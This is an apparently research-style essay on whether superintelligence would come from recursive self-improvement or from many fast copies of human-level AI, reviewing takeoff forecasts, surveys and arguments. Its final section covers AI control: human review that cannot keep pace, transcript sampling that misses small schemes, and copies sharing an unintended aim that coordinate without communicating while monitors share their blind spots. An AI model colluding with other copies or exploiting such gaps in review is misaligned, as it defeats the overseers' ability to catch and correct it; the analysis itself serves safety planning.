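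Chalmers argued in 2010 that people could probably build AI somewhat above the human level without any contribution from AI. He calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children isn't extendible, and copying a brain in software may not be either. But if people reach human-level AI by training a program, they can presumably train a somewhat better one soon afterwards. Chalmers relies on recursive self-improvement only for the much larger improvement needed to reach superintelligence, which he defines as a mind as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse.

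Genewein and colleagues expect that developers could scale today's approach by a few more orders of magnitude. In support, they cite the "bitter lesson" of AI researcher Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods that use more computing tend to work best in the long run. If learning is a search through possible explanations and planning is a search through possible actions, more computing allows more searching, and so more intelligence.

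But they add that brute-force search fails at nearly everything beyond toy problems. Even strong chess programs examine only a tiny fraction of the possible games, and rely on good judgements about which moves are worth examining. Built-in assumptions make search feasible but also limit what it can find, so at some point developers need new ideas as well as more chips. Developers may also run out of high-quality human text later this decade, and would then have to train models on data from simulations or from the models' own work.

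New ideas might include models that keep learning from experience, handle much longer contexts, or learn an internal model of the world for planning. Genewein and colleagues think nobody can forecast larger departures from current methods. Human researchers have made such departures before, so our inability to forecast the next one is no reason to think only AI could find it.

People could build superintelligence without recursive self-improvement, but they probably won't, because doing the work without AI may no longer be practical. Anthropic's models already write most of its code, and a laboratory that wanted to test whether people could reach superintelligence unaided would have to stop using tools that its competitors use.

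### Fast dogs and a million chimpanzees

Vinge explained his doubt about speed by asking whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. It would presumably learn a great deal about what dogs can perceive, such as smells, but still be unable to do arithmetic.

Greater numbers don't seem to make animals more capable either. A chimpanzee's brain is a little under a third the size of a person's, so a million chimpanzees have about as much brain tissue as 300,000 people, fewer than live in Iceland. Icelanders run hospitals and publish novels, but nobody expects a million chimpanzees in one place to invent writing. Chimpanzees pass on some skills, such as fishing for termites with sticks, but each generation adds very little to what it received.

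These comparisons show that speed and numbers can't make up for every difference between minds. Applying them to human-level AI also requires assuming that people are to some better mind as dogs are to people. Few writers have said concretely what the better mind would have. In *Satori Before Singularity*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan asks how much sense we can make of a mind whose architecture is qualitatively superior to ours. He suggests that humans may be limited by a built-in commitment to a metaphysical division between subject and object, which an AI without our biological heritage might overcome. Running a person faster wouldn't remove that commitment, but it is hard to say which scientific problems the commitment prevents people from solving.

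### The abstraction barrier

AI that learns mostly from human writing might never get beyond human concepts, a limit Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. Alexander Lerchner, one of DeepMind's authors, argues that computation alone cannot discover fundamentally new concepts, because that takes an agent that experiences the physical world and connects it to symbols. Today's models learned "force" and "causality" from people who had already extracted those concepts from nature. If models can only combine human concepts, however well, any superhuman performance would come from speed and memory alone.

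Their imagined model with only pre-Newtonian knowledge illustrates this, since it would have to reach general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They mention that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar test in 2025, which is whether an AI with only the information available to Einstein in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. Hassabis said that the AI of 2025 could not.

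Genewein and colleagues describe what is missing using three levels of creativity from the philosopher Margaret Boden. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing style or set of rules, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did in 2016 with a move that astonished professional Go players. Transformative creativity changes the rules or creates a new way of thinking, as quantum theory did. They think AI's achievements so far belong mostly to the first two levels, and that superintelligence may require the third.

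They also say that the barrier might keep each copy at human level while a large group of copies still became superintelligent. This is plausible for problems that existing concepts can solve. OpenAI's agents, for example, settled a question about fluids that mathematicians had already stated precisely. It is much less plausible for problems that need a new concept, because if the way the model learned prevents one copy from forming that concept, it also prevents every other copy with the same training.

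But the barrier may apply to today's models more than to human-level AI. Some people do form new concepts, so a model that never could would fall short of human level in at least one respect. It could still meet DeepMind's definition of AGI, which requires only the ability of a median person, who has never discovered anything like calculus. Copies of a good researcher would be a stronger starting point than copies of a median person, and copies of an Einstein would be stronger still.

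The pre-Newtonian test is also harsher than it looks, because no person in 1660 could have reasoned their way to general relativity either. The theory took over two centuries after Newton, many mathematicians and physicists, and measurements such as the small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. The test gives the model written knowledge but not the time, colleagues or telescopes. A fairer version would let many copies work for the equivalent of centuries and request new observations.

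### Are people already general enough?

The history of science suggests that sufficiently capable minds can achieve much more with more time and greater numbers. People twenty thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today, but no mathematics beyond counting. All later mathematics and science came from people who talked, wrote things down and built on one another's work. Dogs would achieve little even in a thousand years because they can't record what they learn for later dogs.

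The physicist David Deutsch takes this much further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can understand. In his view, there is no higher form of this ability, just as an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can compute anything that any other computer can. Other minds could be faster or remember more, but people can make up the difference with tools. If Deutsch is right, dogs are below a threshold, people are above it, and no further threshold exists. A vastly better kind of mind would then be impossible, with or without recursive self-improvement, and superintelligence would consist mostly of greater speed and numbers.

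This doesn't answer Bostrom's point that practical limits matter more than what is possible in principle. Suppose a phone beats a grandmaster at chess with a billion steps of calculation per move. A person carrying out one step per second would need 32 years to find each move, and would understand the position no better afterwards. A copy running at fifty times human speed would still need more than seven months, so having the right design for a task can matter far more than thinking faster. However, the copy could write the chess program and run it, which is how people have got round the same limitation.

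Eliezer Yudkowsky is best known for his warnings about self-improving AI, but in his story *That Alien Message* (2008), speed and numbers are enough for superintelligence. The story is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 on our scale. The stars begin to flicker, transmitting a message at one bit per second. The message stops after a month and a half, at about four million bits, or half a megabyte. Ten years later a second message arrives, then a third, and so on.

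People work out that each message is a picture from a universe with different physics. By the third picture they understand most of that universe's laws of motion. Thousands of years later they realise that the senders are slow-witted creatures trying to teach them the word for "rock". After its first reply, humanity gets onto the senders' internet, solves their equivalent of protein folding and builds molecular machines. This takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for humanity.

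The people in the story never improve their own design, and their attempts to build AI fail because the hardware melts. They win because they have far more time to think than the aliens. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. On average, one new bit can rule out at most half the remaining possibilities, but human scientists come nowhere near that limit. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

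Considering a theory is much easier than confirming it. Near the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a falling apple differ by about one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. Yudkowsky allows for this by claiming only that relativity would be among the hypotheses. He also accepts that nobody can learn about a quantity from data unrelated to it, so no amount of thought about an apple would reveal how a drug affects the liver.

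The story's heroes also have large advantages over copies of one researcher. They begin with a thousand times as many potential Einsteins per head as our world and with a complete science of their own. The aliens' pictures also happen to contain what people need to work out the aliens' physics. The story shows that human-level minds might extract far more from existing data if they had centuries to study it, but a fictional example can't establish whether most scientific fields already hold that much unused information.

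### When fast minds design better ones

If speed and numbers aren't enough by themselves, fast copies could still create a better mind to work on the hard problems. Bostrom relies on this when he says that speed, collective and quality superintelligence have the same indirect reach. The copies would reach quality superintelligence through AI research, so in this case the copies route depends on self-improvement.

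Strictly, though, the copies need to design a better AI only once. Suppose they spend a year designing a model that is better than any person, and the laboratory then uses that model for medicine and never for AI research. AI has improved AI, but the improvement hasn't fed back into further improvement. One such step might be enough for a mind somewhat better than the best human one. Chalmers's comparison, in which a superintelligence is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, describes a level that would almost certainly take many steps to reach. If AI takes those steps, each building on the last, the process is recursive self-improvement.

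Bostrom's claim also assumes that the minds can design other minds. A civilisation of fast dogs could not reach human intelligence even indirectly, because dogs can't do AI research at any speed. People evidently can, since they have built today's models. If Lerchner is right about the abstraction barrier, copies of a language model might run out of ideas once they had exhausted the known concepts in AI, and a person would have to supply the next concept.

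Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that this dependence on people may not last. If current trends continue, he thinks models may become creative enough to replace human researchers as a source of new research directions, as well as refine existing ideas. He bases this on a pattern across many benchmarks, though he acknowledges that each has flaws. Benchmarks mostly test known kinds of problem, so they are better evidence that models can refine existing ideas than that they can originate new ones.

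The loop could start without such creativity. If the laboratory assigned 6% of its million copies to AI research, the share in Dean's forecast, it would have 60,000 artificial researchers working at fifty times human speed. That is more than the thousands to tens of thousands of people behind recent progress. Even if the copies only tested and refined people's ideas, the next model would arrive sooner and would presumably do the same work better.

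Recursive self-improvement began before anyone had a workforce of human-level copies, because models became useful for programming and running experiments while they were still worse than people at other things. A model only as capable as the median person at everything would not have been useful for this, because the median person can't do AI research. Only a deliberate decision could now keep the use of faster and more numerous copies separate from recursive self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues list regulation and public backlash among the factors that might slow AI progress, but they think economic and military competition could override both.

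Under the standard growth model, recursive self-improvement may fade out after it starts. It may therefore be nearly unavoidable and still contribute less than faster and more numerous copies of human-level AI do.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that self-improvement would then increase its intelligence by orders of magnitude at an accelerating rate. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim this strong needs equally strong evidence, and that nobody has supplied it.

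Thorstad compares it with a 1960 forecast that extrapolated population growth to an infinite number of people by 2026. The world has about 8 billion people, and the United Nations expected the total to level off at around 11 billion. The example supports his warning about extrapolation, but the population has also nearly tripled since the forecast, which shows how much can happen before growth slows.

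Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. His demand for extraordinary evidence weakens the case for the loop far more than the case for copies, since running more copies of an existing model doesn't depend on accelerating growth. His argument that good ideas get harder to find also applies mainly to the loop. He notes that American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. If AI research follows this pattern, each improvement to the model will take more work than the last. Copies that work on other problems will meet the same difficulty, but so will the human experts in DeepMind's comparison, and the difficulty doesn't reduce the number of copies.

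Bottlenecks and physical limits affect both routes. Thorstad points out that an algorithm can run no faster than its slowest part allows, and that better hardware requires mines, factories and energy. The smallest features of modern chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Copies also need chips and power, and they have to wait for experiments. But a laboratory could run millions of copies on the hardware it already has, while a long intelligence explosion would probably need much more hardware.

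Thorstad's remaining objection applies most directly to faster and more numerous copies of AI. The most advanced chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, yet few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. He therefore rejects the idea that "faster, more powerful or more numerous" hardware could cause an intelligence explosion.

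That may be right about an explosion, but superintelligence doesn't require one. Chess programs improved roughly linearly for decades, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The programs then kept improving until no person had a chance against them. Steady progress is enough to pass every human expert if it continues. Progress in chess also looks slower on the logarithmic Elo scale than it would if measured by the odds of winning. Thorstad's evidence makes a mind thousands of times as intelligent as a person look unlikely, or at least hard to define. It has much less bearing on whether many copies of a human-level AI could outperform a research field.

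Thorstad is more convincing when he criticizes other people's arguments for the loop. Chalmers supported his assumption of proportionate gains by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Bostrom assumed that hardware had kept doubling with roughly constant effort, but the effort rose 18-fold.

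### The reply to Thorstad

In *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson defend a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one, has much better arguments behind it and faces weaker objections. They defend the strong version using evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when rapid growth would occur.

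Thorstad answered in an interview recorded in October 2025, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He describes the weak version as the claim that AI keeps improving, but not necessarily at an accelerating rate or to a level far beyond people. He called this "an entirely different claim" that needs its own discussion, and accused its supporters of retreating from earlier writers' claims. He is right that accelerating growth and a break in human history had long been part of the definition, but this doesn't make the weak version false. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, takes a similar position to the weak version. It says that the most extreme take-offs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI's abilities enough to affect safety within a short time.

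The weak version is also close to what speed and numbers might achieve without the loop, so it matters whether copied researchers are worth as much as hired ones. When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper on an online forum, a commenter objected that each human researcher brings different ideas and training, while AI copies are identical. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine Ava, a talented researcher whom a laboratory can duplicate at will. The copies would arrive with no new ideas, but they could retrain and think of some. A laboratory that hired people instead would take the best candidates first, so later hires would on average fall further below Ava's standard.

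The commenter accepted this for a few copies. He replied that a large company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "literal groupthink factory" with all of her blind spots. The experiments with groups of agents support his view, since copies of one model make strongly correlated mistakes. But Kirk-Giannini's comparison with hiring still matters, because human teams also lose output as they grow. Doubling the number of Avas could yield well under twice the output and still be a better investment than hiring the next thousand applicants.

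Since Thorstad's paper, METR has estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress doubled. This is the kind of evidence he asked for, but it covers only about a year, and his objection concerns growth that continues through many rounds. The estimate better supports the weak version.

### Where the main writers stand

Much of the disagreement comes from different standards for superintelligence. The table gives each writer's view of the self-improvement loop and the kind of superintelligence the view applies to.

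| Writer | View of the loop | Kind of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Sufficient, once a machine surpasses every person | A machine far beyond human intelligence |
| Vinge | Not necessary, since networks or enhanced people might also get there | A mind that is better as well as faster |
| Chalmers | Not necessary for the first AI above human level; sufficient for more if gains stay proportionate | A mind as far above people as people are above mice |
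| Bostrom | Not necessary for speed or collective superintelligence; a likely route to quality | All three of his forms |
| Yudkowsky | Likely, and sufficient | A mind that uses evidence far better than people do |
| Hanson | Unimportant | An economy of fast, copied human minds |
| Drexler | Likely, but spread across an industry | A broad range of superhuman services |
| Deutsch | Unimportant | Only greater speed and memory, since no higher kind of mind exists |
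| Thorstad | Unlikely to produce an explosion | A mind orders of magnitude more intelligent than people |
| Kirk-Giannini and Davidson | Plausibly sufficient for rapid progress | Weak and strong versions |
| Genewein and colleagues | One of four routes, of uncertain importance | A system that outperforms large groups of experts |

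## How soon after human-level AI would each route lead to superintelligence?

If a laboratory can run millions of copies when it builds its first human-level model, those copies might amount to a superintelligence within weeks. If it can run only thousands, building up enough copies could take years. Forecasts for the self-improvement route range from a few months to decades, mainly because forecasters disagree about how much AI research depends on computing power and how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments.

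### Spare computing power at the start

A compute overhang, or hardware overhang, is computing power that already exists when somebody finds a way to use it for human-level AI. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, asked how an overhang would affect take-off. They started from a forecast, made in various forms by Solomonoff, Hans Moravec and others, that cheap hardware would match the human brain within a few decades and that human-level software would follow within about two more decades.

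They doubted the second step. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their talk, notes that computing power had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as dramatically. Progress might depend on rare insights, which don't arrive ten times as fast when ten times as many people look for them. Sandberg thought 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working for ten.

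If hardware is the constraint, researchers will build human-level AI as soon as any computer can run it, probably one of the world's largest. They will have little computing power left for more copies, so the population can grow only as hardware improves. If insight is the constraint, hardware will keep improving for years after it is good enough to run human-level AI. By the time someone has the missing idea, existing computers will be able to run many copies at once, or a few very fast ones. Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would lead to a gradual take-off if it came early and a sudden one if it came late.

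Salamon (2011) applied the same reasoning to speed. If software is the bottleneck, the hardware available once that software exists may be able to run it far faster than human thought. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that reaching AGI sooner would probably make take-off slower because the overhang would be smaller. But the race to AGI has led companies to buy far more chips, which enlarges the overhang.

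Modern AI weakens the distinction between the two cases. Shulman and Sandberg's gradual take-off requires the first human-level AI to use nearly all its builders' computing power to run. But the chips that train a model today can run a huge number of copies afterwards, even if hardware was the constraint. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI needs about as much computing power to run as today's systems.

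Daniel Kokotajlo makes a similar point in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). He suspects that take-off will be extremely fast if human-level AI arrives later, because so much computing power will have accumulated and the first successful methods will use it so inefficiently. In the project's own simulations, however, early arrival tends to go with fast take-off, partly because whatever lets AI speed up research before human level also helps it afterwards. Sandberg's rule may therefore apply to copies but not to self-improvement.

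### Starting with few copies

Suppose each copy works at eight times human speed, and the duplication exponent (λ) is 0.5 for the copies and 0.7 for DeepMind's fifty thousand experts. The laboratory then needs about six million copies to make progress ten times as fast as the experts. If it can run 12 million, roughly the number estimated earlier for a model like GPT-5 on OpenAI's chips, it has enough on the first day. If it can run only 6,000, it needs a thousand times as many.

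A thousandfold increase in effective compute takes three years at tenfold growth a year. It takes five years at the fourfold annual growth expected if spending on chips stops rising, and 17 years if falling hardware prices are the only source of growth.

A high cost per copy can delay superintelligence as much as a shortage of chips can. On Ord's figures, the most expensive AI labour costs almost 900 times as much per hour as the cheapest. Closing that gap would take almost three years at tenfold annual growth.

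The number of copies may also grow more slowly than effective compute. Genewein and colleagues point out that more advanced systems might need much more computing power, and that companies may have to use them in contests such as cyber-defence, where attackers will have them too. Developers may also use much of the extra computing power for research or for simulations that generate training data.

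### "AI 2027" and its revisions

The best-documented forecasts of the self-improvement route come from the AI 2027 project. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three steps between four milestones. For each step, it estimates how long people would need without AI's help and how much AI would speed up the work, assuming no increase in the computing power used for training.

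| Milestone | Time people alone would need to reach the next one | How many times faster AI makes software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the best engineer's coding, but faster and in many copies | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the best researcher's whole job, but faster and in many copies | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best researcher | 95 years | 250 |
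| Superintelligence: much better than the best person at every cognitive task | – | 2,000 |

The three steps would take human researchers 118 years in total, but about 13 months in the median forecast. The last step, for example, would take them 95 years, but less than five months at 250 times their pace.

The forecast begins with many fast copies of an AI. It defines a superhuman coder as one that lets a company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected this workforce to make progress only five times as fast, because people would choose the experiments and everyone would wait for the results. The much larger speed-ups at later milestones depend on AI that is better at research, so the forecast is mainly about more capable AI rather than more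 or faster copies.

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that their estimates rely heavily on intuition. Their 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 to a million years of human work. For the whole take-off, it runs from three months to more than 70 years.

In December 2025 the team replaced this forecast with a model centred on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the old forecast, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last if only research taste improves. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the pace of tenfold growth a year, then ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, would take about a year at the old ratio, three years at a constant pace, and nearly eight years at the new ratio.

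The new model's take-offs are faster than this example suggests, because the model also includes growth in computing power and better coding. It gives a 38% chance that take-off will be at least as fast as the old model's median of about a year. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference between the models to the new one's lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. It based that estimate on how fast AI had moved through the human range in other skills.

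Eli Lifland expects a faster take-off than the model predicts. He measures take-off from the arrival of an "automated coder", AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of that point and 43% within three years. Lifland raised these figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of about ten.

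An automated coder may be well below human level at other work, so part of this interval falls before human-level AI. Lifland's median time from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts at practically everything was about 1.25 years, but his median dates for the two milestones were three years apart because both forecasts have long tails of late dates. Subtracting one published date from another therefore doesn't give the expected length of a take-off.

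The latest revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026), added the time a company needs to retrain its models before it can benefit from better software. This made take-off somewhat slower and very fast take-offs less likely. Halstead also adjusted the model's results by hand. To allow for automated chip production, he randomly capped the time from an automated coder to expert-level AI at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped. In a quarter of the simulations, he also set a minimum of six months, in case real research includes slow steps that the model omits.

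Other evidence pointed towards a faster take-off. Early results from an evaluation of research taste led Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. All three forecasters now assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so their figures leave out any delay from regulation or a deliberate pause.

These revisions are better evidence of how hard take-off is to model than of how it would happen. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disagreements about the right model mattered more at that stage than evidence about its inputs, and that he expected little such evidence within a year. Forgetting that companies must retrain their models is a large omission for a forecast measured in months, and Halstead suspects there may be others like it.

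### Forecasts based on the returns to research

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how much software improvements could accelerate AI progress on a fixed stock of chips. They gave about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress at the recent pace into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

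The advance from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took three years. An advance of that size beyond human level would be very important, but it might not meet DeepMind's definition of superintelligence.

Davidson and Houlden mostly rely on trends in how efficiently AI reaches a given level of performance, and they express all gains as more parallel workers. The AI Futures Project considers this unnatural and prefers to estimate the quality of AI's research decisions directly. Efficiency is easier to measure, but a forecast based on it may miss improvements that no number of extra workers could match.

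Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation. They use Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research, which are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. Returns above 1 mean that progress accelerates. The calculation assumes that these returns persist and that no other bottleneck appears. If the returns are divided by three, as Ho and Whitfill do to account for the computing used in experiments, they fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress would slow down instead.

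In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates two kinds of improvement that most growth models combine. Efficiency is how much research AI does per chip on the tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. He objects that the standard model implies enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

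In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating on fixed chips only if both of these returns exceed 1:

efficiency returns = λη ÷ β

capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β)

In this model, η (eta) is how strongly advances in AI raise efficiency, μ (mu) is how strongly they shrink the share of tasks only people can do, and σ is how easily one research task can substitute for another. As before, β is the depletion exponent. Efficiency gains alone eventually stop helping because the tasks AI can't do limit progress, while improving only capability spreads the same number of AI workers over more and more tasks.

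Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations. That share is 0% in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly and 85% in the fifth where it improves fastest. He models only the computing used to run AI workers, so a shortage of computing for experiments or training could still prevent an explosion.

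Once AI can do every research task as well as people, the capability limit in his model no longer matters. The outcome then depends only on the efficiency condition, which he finds almost exactly balanced between acceleration and decline. Better evidence that AI can automate research would therefore reveal little about how long take-off would last.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, doubt that a laboratory could compress progress this way. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, they said that calling the coming change an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, trade, finance and law. They think AI progress likewise needs more chips, more data and experience from wide use, in addition to more thinking.

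They do expect large effects eventually. Their paper *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concluded that AI able to replace most human labour could plausibly make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. They differ from Forethought mainly over what has to grow first. If progress needs the whole economy to build and adopt more technology, superintelligence probably arrives years or decades after human-level AI, even with abundant AI researchers.

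### What surveys of AI researchers say

AI researchers as a group have expected a longer interval than most of these models predict. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 respondents how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of human-level AI, and within thirty years. The median answers were 10% and 75%.

The research group AI Impacts asked a similar question in 2022, and 738 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences responded. The median estimate was again a 10% chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of human-level AI, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

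Respondents to the 2022 survey also assessed an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and development and the resulting feedback makes technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument an "about even chance" of being broadly correct. Katja Grace and colleagues asked a larger group of researchers the same question in 2023, and opinion was still divided (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

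These answers are weak evidence because they depend so much on wording. As the AI Futures Project notes, the 2023 survey's median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. The two achievements are nearly the same, so many respondents probably hadn't thought carefully about either forecast. The surveys also took place before AI agents wrote most of the code at leading companies.

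For the most recent and much smaller study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might happen. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading companies. Company researchers know more about unreleased systems, but they work for firms that benefit if investors expect rapid progress.

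### Four inputs that set the interval

The table uses the examples above to show how much each input could matter by itself.

| Input | Short interval | Long interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power at the start | Enough for 12 million copies: no wait | Enough for 6,000 copies: three years at tenfold yearly growth |
| Cost per copy | $0.40 per hour of human work: a fixed budget buys 62 million workers | $350 per hour: the same budget buys 71,000, a delay of almost three years |
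| Strength of bottlenecks | Six months of unavoidable waiting in a ten-year project: just over six months | Five years of unavoidable waiting: more than five years |
| Whether the loop compounds | Each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last: a thousandfold gain in about a year | Each takes 1.2 times as long: nearly eight years |

The first two inputs matter most for the copies route because together they determine how many copies can start work. A small start matters less with a compounding loop. If the population doubled on the faster schedule in the table, a laboratory with 6,000 copies would reach six million in about one year instead of three.

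Bottlenecks can delay either route however many copies the laboratory starts with, especially in fields such as medicine.

### What the first months would show

A laboratory can start its whole population of copies within days or weeks, so adding copies causes a jump in progress. After that, the population grows only as fast as chips and efficiency allow. If it grows at a constant rate, each doubling takes the same time. Self-improvement may start more slowly, because the first better model has to be trained before it can help. But if each improvement is larger than the last, or takes less time, the growth rate keeps rising.

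The two patterns could look alike at first. Suppose AI research output rises 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. Such growth is faster than exponential, though Ord points out that it need not lead towards infinity. After three months, the total gain is 72%, compared with 73% for steady growth of 20% a month, so measuring the total would hardly distinguish them. If both trends continued for a year, the accelerating one would multiply output about 310-fold and the steady one about ninefold.

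Putting the copies to work gradually can also look like acceleration from a better model. If the laboratory takes six months to give all its copies useful work, research will speed up throughout those months even if the model doesn't improve. With three-month training runs, the laboratory could train only about two new generations in that time, too few to establish a trend.

The performance of a single copy would distinguish self-improvement from added copies better than the laboratory's total output would. If the laboratory only adds copies, one copy with a fixed number of tokens should do no better on hard problems after six months than on the first day. With self-improvement, it should solve more of them or need fewer tokens to solve the same ones. Tadepalli thinks the most valuable thing to measure is how quickly leading models are becoming more efficient, because existing estimates differ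 by a factor of about ten.

Outsiders would need the companies' help to see most of this. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring developers to report how much of their research AI does and how quickly their algorithms improve. They also want to know how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

Public measures may become less useful when forecasters need them. Kokotajlo worries that METR will have largely stopped measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks are so expensive to create and to test on people. He would prefer regular studies of how much AI speeds up programmers. In August 2026 he estimated that AI made coding about twice as fast, and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. If that doubling time kept shrinking after human-level AI arrived, it would be a sign of compounding,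 unless the company was also adding chips faster.

A laboratory could rule that out by keeping its chips, staff and number of copies fixed for several generations of models. But this could take most of a year, and few companies would want to stop adding copies for that long while their competitors continued.

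## What does each route mean for keeping AI under control?

Faster copies give people less time to check what AI systems are doing. With more copies, any fault in the model affects a larger workforce. Self-improvement creates a different problem, because an untested model soon replaces the one people have tested.

### Checking work at fifty times human speed

Amodei expects copies to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If people review a copy's work once a week, each review has to cover work that would take a person between ten weeks and almost two years. At fifty times human speed, a board of directors that meets monthly would have to discuss about four years of human-paced work from each copy.

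More frequent checks would slow the copies down. Suppose each copy stops for approval after every eight hours of its own working time, which is just under ten minutes of real time. If a person needs ten minutes to check the work, the copy spends half its time waiting, and one reviewer can keep up with only two copies. A million copies would need about half a million reviewers on duty at any moment. A company with competitors would be tempted to drop most of the approvals.

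Reading everything afterwards is no easier. The 10,000 agents that settled the Navier–Stokes problem wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Almost 50,000 people, each reading 380 words per minute without a break, would have needed another 88 hours to read it all. A proof checker could confirm the result, so nobody had to. Speed therefore causes the least trouble where software can check the finished product, although a correct proof doesn't show what else the agents did.

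In other fields, reviewers can read a random sample of transcripts, which record what each copy wrote and did. If they read one transcript in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of reading at least one from a harmful scheme involving 1,000 copies, but a 1% chance if the scheme involves ten. To catch the scheme, they must also recognise it, and the transcripts must be genuine.

### One model behind every worker

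A laboratory that runs a million copies of one model can spend months examining that model, and what it learns about the parameters applies to every copy. An employer couldn't examine a million people that closely. If the laboratory finds a flaw, it can retrain the model and replace every copy at once.

Testing can miss rare faults that a large number of copies would produce often. Suppose a model does something harmful in one task out of 100,000. A laboratory that runs 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If it then deployed a million copies that each did ten tasks a day, they would cause about 100 harmful incidents a day.

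A bad aim could be much worse than a random fault, because the copies might act on it together. A dishonest employee usually has honest colleagues who may notice and object, but if a model has an aim that its developer didn't intend, all its copies may have it. They might cooperate without communicating, since each could guess what the others would do, much as many of Anthropic's agents chose the same name for a code branch. A copy assigned to watch other copies may also overlook the same things they do.

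In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo applied this to society as a whole. He imagined one to five companies that each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, so that about ten minds would decide almost everything. The example suggests that a laboratory should have a competitor's model check its copies, since mixing different companies' models made errors more independent in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments with small models.

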